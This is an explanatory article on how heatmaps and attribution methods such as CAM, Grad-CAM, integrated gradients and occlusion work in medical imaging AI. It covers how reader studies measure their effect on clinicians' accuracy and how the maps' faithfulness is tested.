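# Heatmaps in medical imaging AI and their effect on clinicians' accuracy

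## How AI advice reaches a clinician, and how its effect is measured

In medical imaging, a heatmap is a coloured layer over an X-ray, scan, tissue slide or photograph of skin. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems that classify such images display a heatmap next to their answer, with the warmest colours over the regions that supposedly influenced the answer most. Clinicians are meant to use the map to check the answer against the image. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists cases with and without the maps. The results matter in the clinic, and they also bear on how well specialists can judge a model's output from evidence about its internals.

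Most of these systems are in radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on that list in September 2026, of which 1,230 (76%) were in radiology. The latest decision in the count dates from 29 June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A study reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found a similar share at the end of 2025, with 1,094 of 1,430 devices in radiology and only nine in pathology.

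The FDA says its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive, because it finds devices mainly through AI-related terms in their public summaries. The radiology entries include MRI scanners and ultrasound machines as well as diagnostic software, and the list does not record whether a product displays a heatmap. Authorisation is also weak evidence that a device benefits patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that, of 1,357 devices cleared by December 2025, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for outcomes such as death or readmission. Most of what researchers know about how heatmaps affect clinicians comes from experiments on stored images.

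### From image to advice

A doctor looking at a chest X-ray from a patient with sudden breathlessness may want to know whether the patient has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Software first shrinks the image to the fixed size the model accepts and standardises the brightness of its pixels. Shrinking can affect the result because it may blur the faint line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.

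The pixel values then pass through the layers of a classifier, a model trained on many labelled X-rays. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.82. A score of 0.82 can safely be read as an 82% chance of pneumothorax only if someone has checked that about 82 of every 100 images with scores near 0.82 come from patients who have the condition. Otherwise, the scores only rank images from less to more suspicious.

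The software turns the score into advice by comparing it with a threshold set by the developer or the hospital. If the threshold is 0.5, an image that scores higher appears on the radiologist's screen with a flag such as "pneumothorax suspected". Some products also display the score. In those that don't, the radiologist sees the same flag for a score of 0.51 as for 0.99.

An AI flag with no explanation gives the radiologist nothing to examine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, compares it to a pathology report that consists of the word "malignant" and a confidence of 94%. Radiologists remain professionally accountable for the diagnosis, so they need some way to tell good advice from bad. For example, some models meant to detect pneumothorax have instead learned to detect the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat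 it. Such a model scores well on patients who already have a drain but fails on untreated patients, for whom the advice would have been useful. A heatmap that highlighted the drain but not the edge of the lung would give the radiologist a reason to discount the flag.

The heatmap is meant to let the radiologist check the AI's advice and overrule it when the colours fall in the wrong place. This works only if the map reflects what the model actually used and the radiologist draws the right conclusion from it, and both are empirical questions.

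### Measuring accuracy

Suppose the classifier processes 100 chest X-rays, and later CT scans establish that 20 of the patients had a pneumothorax.

| | Model flags it | Model does not flag it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax present | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Suppose 20 of 100 cases are diseased, and a reader flags 16 of those and 8 of the healthy ones. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader doesn't flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 of 24, or 67%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. In screening, where almost everyone is healthy, it can be a few per cent even for a good reader.

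Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 88% in this table. A program that never flagged anything would still get 80%, because 80 of the patients are healthy. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity. On this measure, the classifier gets 85% and the program that never flags anything gets 50%, the same as random guessing.

All of these figures change with the threshold. At a lower threshold, the model might catch 18 of the 20 cases but raise 20 false alarms instead of 8. Sensitivity would then rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 75%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties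 counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

Researchers apply the same measures to clinicians. They can calculate sensitivity and specificity for a radiologist who answers yes or no, and also an AUC for one who rates her suspicion on a scale. The AUC helps show whether an aid has improved her judgement or only made her more suspicious of every case. That added suspicion raises sensitivity and lowers specificity but leaves the AUC about the same.

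### Reader studies and their designs

In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard, such as a biopsy result or the agreed verdict of an expert panel. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an early study of mammography software, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had been judged negative at screening, including 31 from women whose cancer was found before their next screening. With software marks on the images, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the radiologists also recalled more of the women without cancer (23.9%, up from 16.9%). Balanced accuracy, calculated from the study's counts, rose only from 57.6% to 59.1% because the additional false alarms offset most of the gain in sensitivity.

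In a crossover study, each reader interprets the same cases with and without the aid, usually some weeks apart and in random order. Radiologists differ a lot in skill, and comparing each one with herself removes those differences from the results, so researchers need few readers. But readers can remember a striking case for longer than the gap between sessions, and a reader who has seen the software fail on a certain kind of image may use that knowledge in the session without it.

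Randomising clinicians into groups avoids the problem, because each clinician works under only one condition. However, differences in skill between the groups add noise to the comparison. With ten readers per group, two unusually good radiologists in one group can produce a difference that looks like an effect of the software, so this design needs many more people.

Some studies have all readers work first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with the answer and a heatmap. This design is cheap and easy to organise, but its results are the hardest to interpret. By the last phase, readers have had more practice with the task and the software, or they are tired. If they do better, the heatmap or the practice may have helped, and researchers can't tell which unless other readers went through the phases in a different order.

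Researchers also choose when to show the advice. They can have the clinician commit to an answer, then reveal the AI's output and allow a revision. This records exactly which answers changed, and in which direction. However, a second look at the image can improve a reading even without AI, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it. If the advice is on the screen from the start, the study is closer to how many products work, but the researchers never learn what the clinician would have concluded unaided. The reader may also anchor on the advice, that is, stay too close to the first information she got. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, 2026) describes how readers in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening with first results in 2023, looked at each mammogram without the software's marks and then with them.

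In MASAI, a trial in live screening, radiologists in the control group found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened. In the reader study with nineteen radiologists, about one case in four was a cancer. Researchers include a high proportion of cancers in reader studies because they would otherwise need thousands of images. But readers who expect disease look for it differently, and they know that no patient will suffer from a mistake. By choosing the cases, the researchers also decide how often the AI's advice is wrong, which can determine whether the advice appears to help.

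### Three comparisons

Studies of "explainable AI" in the clinic report at least three different comparisons, which readers often confuse. For example, radiologists might get 75% of cases right alone, 82% with the AI's answer, and 80% with both the answer and a heatmap.

AI alone gives a gain of seven points over no AI, while AI plus a heatmap gives a gain of five. Adding the map to the same AI therefore loses two points. This difference is the added effect of the map, and only the comparison with AI alone isolates it. An author could still truthfully write that AI with heatmaps improved diagnosis, and most people would take this as evidence for heatmaps. A study without an AI-only condition can't measure the map's added effect, however many readers it has.

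Trials of AI support in general call for the same care. MASAI's intervention group found 244 cancers against 203 in the control group, with almost half the reading workload. The software in that group marked suspicious regions, but it also gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The result reflects both functions, so the trial doesn't show what the marks contributed. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), an older randomised trial with 31,057 women, compared one reader using software with two readers. That comparison suits a clinic short of radiologists, but it doesn't measure what software adds to a single reader.

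### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Average accuracy also doesn't show how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance).

In the table of 100 X-rays, the model's advice is right in 88 cases and wrong in 12 (four missed, eight false alarms). If a radiologist accepts 6 of the 12 wrong answers and rejects 11 of the 88 right ones, she makes 83 correct diagnoses, five fewer than the model alone. If a heatmap simply makes all the advice more persuasive, she might accept 9 of the wrong answers and reject only 4 of the right ones. Her total would rise to 87, but she would catch three of the model's errors instead of six.

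A study that reported only accuracy would count this as a success for the map. But if the cases were harder and the advice were wrong 40 times in 100, the same behaviour would lower her score from about 73 to about 67. The better studies therefore report results separately for right and wrong advice.

Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own reading of the evidence. A missing alert can trigger it as easily as a false one. Conti gives the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session, using a tool that highlights suspicious lesions with heatmaps. When one mammogram shows no highlight, she signs it off as negative without a close look and misses a small cancer. A single miss like this proves little, since she might have overlooked the same lesion unaided. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers need either the answer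 she gave before seeing the advice or a comparable group of readers who never saw it.

### An earlier case: computer-aided detection in mammography

Radiologists used software that marks images long before the current generation of models. According to IntuitionLabs, the first radiology device on the FDA's list is ImageChecker, from 1998. It was a computer-aided detection (CAD) system, a program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. American clinics eventually used CAD in more than 70% of screening examinations, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

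In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of how computer-aided detection (CAD) had affected mammography in practice. They followed 222,135 women at 43 sites from 1998 to 2002, when seven of the sites adopted CAD. After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and positive predictive value from 4.1% to 3.2%, according to NEJM Clinician's summary. The drop in specificity means 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while the cancer detection rate stayed the same. Sensitivity rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, and Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that the team thought a firm verdict needed larger studies.

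A year later, a group led by Gromet challenged this finding, reporting that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. A larger study in 2015, with 271 radiologists at 66 facilities and 323,973 women, found lower sensitivity with CAD (85.3%) than without it (87.3%) and nearly identical specificity (91.6% and 91.4%), as cited in *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*. These studies all compare reading with the software to reading without it. CAD's mark was itself the advice, so radiologists had no separate answer to check it against.

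## Attribution maps and output overlays

Two programs might show a radiologist the same chest X-ray with the same red patch over the top of the left lung. Developers trained one program only to predict whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, and a separate calculation then estimated which part of the image raised the program's score for pneumothorax. That patch is an attribution map, also called a saliency map. The other program was trained on X-rays in which radiologists had outlined the trapped air, so its patch, called an output overlay, directly predicts where the air is. The two kinds of patch can go wrong in different ways, and the radiologist can't tell them apart by their colours.

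### Class activation mapping

Most attribution maps in medical imaging come from convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers combine the patterns of earlier ones, and their grids are usually smaller. The last convolutional layer may have hundreds of feature maps with only 7 by 7 cells each.

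Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed how to turn these grids into a heatmap with very little extra work. Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), needs a network that ends in a particular way: it averages each feature map over all its cells, multiplies each average by a weight for the class in question, and adds up the results. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight of that map for class $c$. The network adds up the cells first and applies the weights afterwards, but weighting every cell first and adding up at the end gives the same total. Apart from a constant for the averaging, the class score is therefore

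$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\Big(\sum_k f_k(x,y)\,w_k^c\Big).$$

The sum in brackets belongs to a single cell, and these sums make up the map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

The cells of the map add up to the score, so CAM gives an exact breakdown of the score at the last layer. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and colours it. *CheXNet* (2017), which introduced a pneumonia classifier for chest X-rays, used CAM this way.

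The breakdown is exact only for the last layer. Each cell depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, the area of the image that feeds into it. In a deep network, this area can cover much of the X-ray, so the value of a warm cell over the left lung may depend partly on pixels elsewhere. CAM also limits the design of the network. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of several standard classifiers and retrain them, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

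### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed this restriction. The method works on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining, and it is now one of the most common ways to make heatmaps in radiology. It replaces CAM's built-in weights with weights calculated from gradients. Each gradient is the rate at which the class score changes with the value in one cell of a feature map.

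Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ before the network converts it to a probability, $A^k_{ij}$ the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ the number of cells. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight equal to its average gradient:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero:

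$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

For a network with the final layers that CAM requires, these weights match CAM's up to a constant factor. That factor disappears when the software rescales the colours, so the remaining difference is the ReLU.

To see what the ReLU does, suppose the last layer has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to the thin line of a lung edge that has pulled away from the chest wall, and its weight for pneumothorax is 0.5. The other responds to ordinary lung markings, which count against a pneumothorax, and its weight is −0.25.

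$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and the ReLU turns this into

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the top-left cell is coloured. The other three look identical, but they are blank for different reasons. The top-right cell held evidence against pneumothorax, a negative value that the ReLU set to zero. In the bottom-left cell, one unit of evidence for the diagnosis cancelled one unit against it. The bottom-right cell held no evidence either way. The cells add up to 1 before the ReLU and 2 after it, so the heatmap makes the evidence for pneumothorax look stronger than it was.

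Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to locate objects in photographs. In a photo of a cat and a dog, a region that lowers the score for "cat" probably belongs to the dog, and without the ReLU the maps sometimes spread beyond the cat. This suits photographs, but a radiologist weighing a diagnosis also wants to know about the findings against it. Their paper also describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to show contrary evidence. In the example, it would colour only the top-right cell, with a value of 1, and would still not show the cancelled evidence in the bottom left.

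Averaging the gradients can also mislead because different gradients can produce the same weight. The first feature map's weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 0.5 in every cell, or from gradients of 0 in the left column and 1 in the right. In the second case, the score doesn't respond to the left column at all, yet Grad-CAM still produces the same picture, with colour only in the top left.

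*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each cell by its own gradient before adding the feature maps together. With gradients of 0 on the left and 1 on the right, the first feature map then contributes nothing, because its only nonzero values are on the left. The paper proves that HiResCAM shows the locations the model used if the network ends in a single fully connected layer (one that gives each cell of each feature map its own weight). Grad-CAM has no such guarantee for these networks, and on ordinary photographs its maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's.

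### Why the colours form a blurred patch

If a classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and ends in a 7 by 7 grid, each grid cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the X-ray covers 40 cm of the patient's body, that square is almost 6 cm wide.

The software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which smoothly blends the values of neighbouring cells across the space between their centres. A single high-value cell among low-value ones becomes a patch that is brightest in the middle and fades out 32 pixels from its centre on each side. The soft edge comes from the enlargement and doesn't trace anything in the patient. Such a map can direct a radiologist to the upper left of the chest, but it can't show the outline of a collapsed lung or separate two nodules 2 cm apart.

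A finer grid helps locate objects. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, a standard classifier with a 7 by 7 grid, with a shortened version that had a 14 by 14 grid. The task was to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses allowed. The original failed on 49.3% of images and the shortened version on 43.0%, even though it was the weaker classifier. They think the original drew poor boxes because its grid was coarse.

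### Integrated gradients

Other methods carry the calculation back to the pixels. The simplest colours each pixel by its gradient, meaning how much the class score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This fails when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no importance, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. In an X-ray with an obvious pneumothorax, the score may be so close to its maximum that no small change affects it, and the gradient map may then miss the finding that produced the score.

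Their method, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline that is supposed to contain no information, usually a black image. The software brightens the baseline step by step until it becomes the real image. It calculates the gradients at each step, averages them over all the steps, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel and its baseline. For image $x$, baseline $x'$ and model $F$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

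$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example with one input, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. More generally, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline, a property called completeness. Developers can use this property to check their arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total.

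Integrated gradients also keeps negative values. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The rims of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, and they concluded that the network focused on the boundaries. A display that showed the size of each value without its sign would highlight both parts, and a doctor couldn't see which was positive and which was negative.

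The choice of baseline can hide important pixels. A pixel that matches its baseline gets an attribution of zero, even if the model relies on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal get no attribution because the baseline is also black. Air looks dark on chest X-rays, so with a black baseline, a pocket of trapped air will receive little attribution even if the model relies on it heavily. Developers can instead use a blurred copy of the image or random noise, or average over many baselines. Each option involves a different assumption about what an image without the disease would look like.

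Sometimes knowing exactly what a model computes doesn't settle which attribution is right. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, so the output is 1. Integrated gradients credits all of it to the input with value 1, because that input is the smaller one along the whole path from the baselines to the actual values. The Shapley method switches the inputs from their baselines to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

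They nevertheless argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties, such as giving equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, then proves uniqueness from several other sets of properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that these proofs strengthen the case for the method but points out that each one fixes the type of attribution and the path from baseline to image in advance. The proofs therefore don't show whether a black image was the right baseline for a hospital's X-rays.

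### SmoothGrad

Pixel-level gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that much of this speckle arises because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. As they gradually changed one photograph into another that looked identical to a person, the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply, although the network classified every image correctly.

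SmoothGrad averages out the fluctuations. The software makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, calculates a gradient map for every copy, and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big).$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise at 10% to 20% of the pixel-value range, and using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference.

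Smilkov and colleagues had no correct map to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. But the specks could be accurate, since, as they acknowledge, a network might depend on pixels scattered all over an image. A tidy map is easier to read, but its tidiness isn't evidence that it describes the model better.

The final colouring can also change the impression a map gives. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps these extremes, the map can come out almost entirely black. Some programs also multiply the map by the original image, which makes it look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the image itself. In a chest X-ray, the ribs could appear in the heatmap for this reason alone.

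### Occlusion

Occlusion shows which parts of an image affect a network's prediction, without using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability fell when the square covered a region that mattered to the prediction. In a photo of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

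Their second example shows that the feature map with the strongest response may not show what the classifier relies on most. In a photo of a car, that map picked out text on the bodywork, but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel.

Occlusion is easy to understand because it is an experiment on the model, but it is slow. Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels takes 625 runs of the model, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward one. The result also depends on the size of the square. If a patient has two lesions and either would be enough for a high score, covering one of them may not change the score, and the map will then leave both uncoloured. A score can also fall simply because the training images included no X-rays with a grey square in them. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to all tests that alter pixels.

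LIME, a widely used method related to occlusion, hides many combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* notes that LIME's results can depend on the settings the developer chooses.

### Boxes, outlines and probability maps

A classifier can be trained on images labeled only for whether they show the disease. Training a model to produce output overlays requires experts to record where the disease is.

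A detection model learns from thousands of scans in which radiologists have drawn a box around every target, such as a nodule. It learns to propose boxes, each with a score, and training penalises it for missing nodules, boxing healthy tissue, and placing edges badly. To decide whether a box counts as a hit when testing the model, researchers usually measure intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the expert's box, divided by the total area the two cover. If two 10 by 10 mm boxes are offset sideways by 5 mm, they share 50 square millimetres and together cover 150, which gives 0.33. A common rule requires at least 0.5, so the model's box would count as a miss, although a radiologist who looked at it would probably find the nodule.

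A segmentation model estimates the probability that each pixel shows disease, and the software draws an outline around the pixels above a threshold. Researchers usually compare this outline with a reference outline using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Two boxes of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels have a Dice score of 100 divided by 200, or 0.5. A model can get a high score by tracing a large tumour well while missing a small one next to it, so good studies also count missed lesions.

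A scanned tissue slide can measure 100,000 pixels on a side, which is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into more than 150,000 patches of 256 by 256 pixels. Pathologists outline the tumour on a set of training slides, and a classifier uses patches labelled from these outlines to learn to predict each patch's tumour probability. Colouring the patches by probability produces a map that closely resembles an attribution map, but each colour shows a separate prediction for one patch, which researchers can compare with a pathologist's outline on slides the model has never seen.

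For all of these displays, the experts' marks are the reference standard. Experts disagree, especially about where a tumour ends, so even a perfect model would score below the maximum.

### What each kind of map claims

An output overlay is meant to show where disease is present, and it is wrong if the patient has no disease at the marked place. An attribution map is instead meant to show which region the model used to reach its score, so it is wrong if the model did not use that region.

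*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls an attribution map plausible if it matches what a clinician expects and faithful if it reflects the model's computation. If a pneumothorax classifier has learned to detect the chest drain, a map that colours the drain is faithful, even though the drain isn't the disease. A map that colours the edge of the lung instead would convince a radiologist but misrepresent the model. The review describes a plausible but unfaithful map as the more worrying kind of failure, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. By contrast, if a segmentation model outlined the drain as trapped air, the radiologist could see the mistake on the X-ray.

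People often conflate the two properties. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes Grad-CAM and similar methods as highlighting the regions that most influence a prediction and as offering explanations aligned with clinical knowledge. A map can't do both if the model has learned something that clinicians would reject.

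Selvaraju and colleagues showed that an implausible map can be useful. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search, and Grad-CAM showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training photos, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more female doctors and male nurses to the training photos, accuracy on a more balanced set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps that revealed the network's bias would have scored badly if judged by how well they matched the features a person would use.

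For the same reason, expert marks can't show whether an attribution map is faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photo of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients also highlighted part of the leaf. If the network used the leaf to recognise the butterfly, the map correctly included it. Researchers need other tests for faithfulness, and some popular attribution methods have failed them.

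An attribution map also doesn't mean that the model found any disease. Selvaraju and colleagues made changes to a photo of a dog and a cat that a person wouldn't notice, but that led the network to give "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues presented this as a strength of the method, which it may be for finding objects. In a clinic, it means that software can draw a neat pneumothorax map for an X-ray that the model classifies as clear.

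An output overlay does not show how the model produced it. For example, a segmentation model could outline the trapped air correctly because it detected a nearby drain.

### Borderline cases

**Class activation maps used as detectors.** The value of a cell in a class activation map, $\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, is both its share of the class score and what the final layer would produce if applied to that cell alone, which makes it a crude local prediction. Zhou and colleagues used these predictions to draw a box around the largest connected region of cells above 20% of the map's maximum. With some refinements, their best network failed on 37.1% of test images, compared with 26.7% for GoogLeNet trained on boxes.

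*Robust Detection Outcome* (2023) applies a similar procedure to CheXNet. The software rescales each map to a range of 0 to 255 and draws boxes around the regions above 60 and above 180. The warmest point on every map therefore reaches 255, so even a healthy patient's X-ray gets a box unless the classifier's score suppresses it. A box labelled "pneumonia" is a claim about the patient, so researchers should score the program that produces it like any other detector. A badly placed box doesn't show that the map misrepresented the model, since the model may have used that region.

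**Attention in slide-level models.** Some pathology models learn from a single label for the whole slide, with no regions outlined. The model converts each patch of the slide into a list of numbers, assigns the patch an attention weight, and uses the weighted sum of the lists to classify the slide. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and software often displays them as a heatmap. The model computes them as part of its prediction, whereas an attribution map is estimated afterward. They show how much each patch counted, but not whether it counted for or against cancer.

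Suppose a slide has three patches with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the final layer would score them −1, 2 and 8 for cancer. Their contributions are then −0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. An attention map would give the warmest colour to the patch that lowered the cancer score and the coldest to the patch that raised it most. The map shows only part of the model's calculation, so a pathologist who read it as a tumour map would look in the wrong place.

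**Attention in vision-language models.** Vision-language models take an image and a question and produce an answer or a whole report. For each word, they calculate attention weights over the image patches in dozens of layers, and in several parallel parts of each layer. A developer has to select or average these weights to get a single map, and different choices can give different maps. Each word also depends on the words before it. After "chest drain in place for", a model could produce "pneumothorax" without using the image. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same general point about an earlier type of language model, in which attention was only one of several routes from input to output.

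Developers can also compute gradient maps for a single answer. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the colour of a fire hydrant, the Grad-CAM map for "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant and the map for "yellow" covered its cap. But if a vision-language model has learned to give the coordinates of a lesion, the resulting box is an output overlay. So is a sentence such as "the lung edge is visible at the left apex", which a radiologist can check against the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that such written reasons may be rationalisations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

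Vendors and researchers use "heatmap" for both attribution maps and output overlays. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* tells radiologists that a warm-coloured region showing where an algorithm detected a nodule on a chest CT is a saliency map. That is true if the software calculated the colours from a classifier's score for the whole scan. But if the developers trained the algorithm on marked nodules and the colours show what it found, the region is an output overlay.

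**Boxes drawn by radiologists.** In some reader studies, a radiologist draws a box or an outline, and the researchers present it to participants as the work of an AI. This gives the researchers full control over which advice is wrong. Like an output overlay, the box marks where disease is supposed to be, but there is no model behind it, so the question of whether it faithfully describes one doesn't arise. Such a study can show how clinicians respond when someone points at a region, but not how they would respond to real Grad-CAM maps, which are blurrier than a human's box and have errors less like a human's.

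### What a reader can check

A radiologist can check an output overlay in each case by looking at the marked place and deciding whether the disease is there. She must also search the unmarked parts of the image, because the overlay doesn't show what the model missed. She can't tell from the image alone whether an attribution map is right. A misplaced map is a reason to doubt the model's advice, but a map that falls on the lesion doesn't confirm that the model used the lesion. She depends on tests by the developer or independent researchers to establish that.

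| Display | What to look for on the screen | What to ask the developer or find in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection box or outline | Is there disease inside it, and is any left outside? | How many lesions did the model miss, and how many false marks did it make per image? |
| Patch probability map | Does the tissue in the high-probability patches look like tumour? | Does a given colour mean the same probability on every slide? |
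| CAM or Grad-CAM | What is the model's score? A low score can come with a warm map. | How coarse is the grid, and does the software rescale each image's colours? |
| Integrated gradients or SmoothGrad | Are evidence for and evidence against in different colours? | Which baseline or noise level did the developers use, and does the map change much with another? |
| Occlusion map | Could a second lesion have kept the score high when the first was covered? | How large was the covering patch, and what filled it? |
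| CAM turned into boxes | Is there disease inside the box? | How do the boxes compare with expert marks, including on healthy patients? |
| Attention map | Does the warmest region actually support the diagnosis? | Which layers does the map combine, and does removing the warm patches lower the score? |
| Box drawn by a radiologist | Is there disease inside it? | Did participants believe it came from an AI, and how did the researchers choose the errors? |

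## Whether the map shows what the model used and where the disease is

Researchers test whether an attribution map is faithful by changing the model or the image and checking whether the map changes as it should. They test localisation, or how well the map matches the location of the disease, by comparing the map with an area radiologists marked. A good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on the other.

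Suppose a model is trained on X-rays from a large hospital and a clinic. Pneumonia is far more common at the hospital, where technicians place a metal marker in the corner of every X-ray. The model can then score well at predicting pneumonia by detecting the marker. A faithful map of a model that does this colours the corner, and it gets zero for localisation because the pneumonia is in the lungs. A method that coloured any dense patch in the lungs, whatever the model did, would often score well for localisation without being faithful.

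### Randomisation tests

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, and a map that reflects how the network reached its answers should look different. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps do change. They randomised the layers one after another, starting with the one nearest the output, until nothing learned remained, and compared the map at each stage with the original.

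In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they can't depend on the relationship between images and labels. The researchers give the example of CT scans. If someone assigned diagnoses to the scans at random and the map stayed the same, it would not have explained anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

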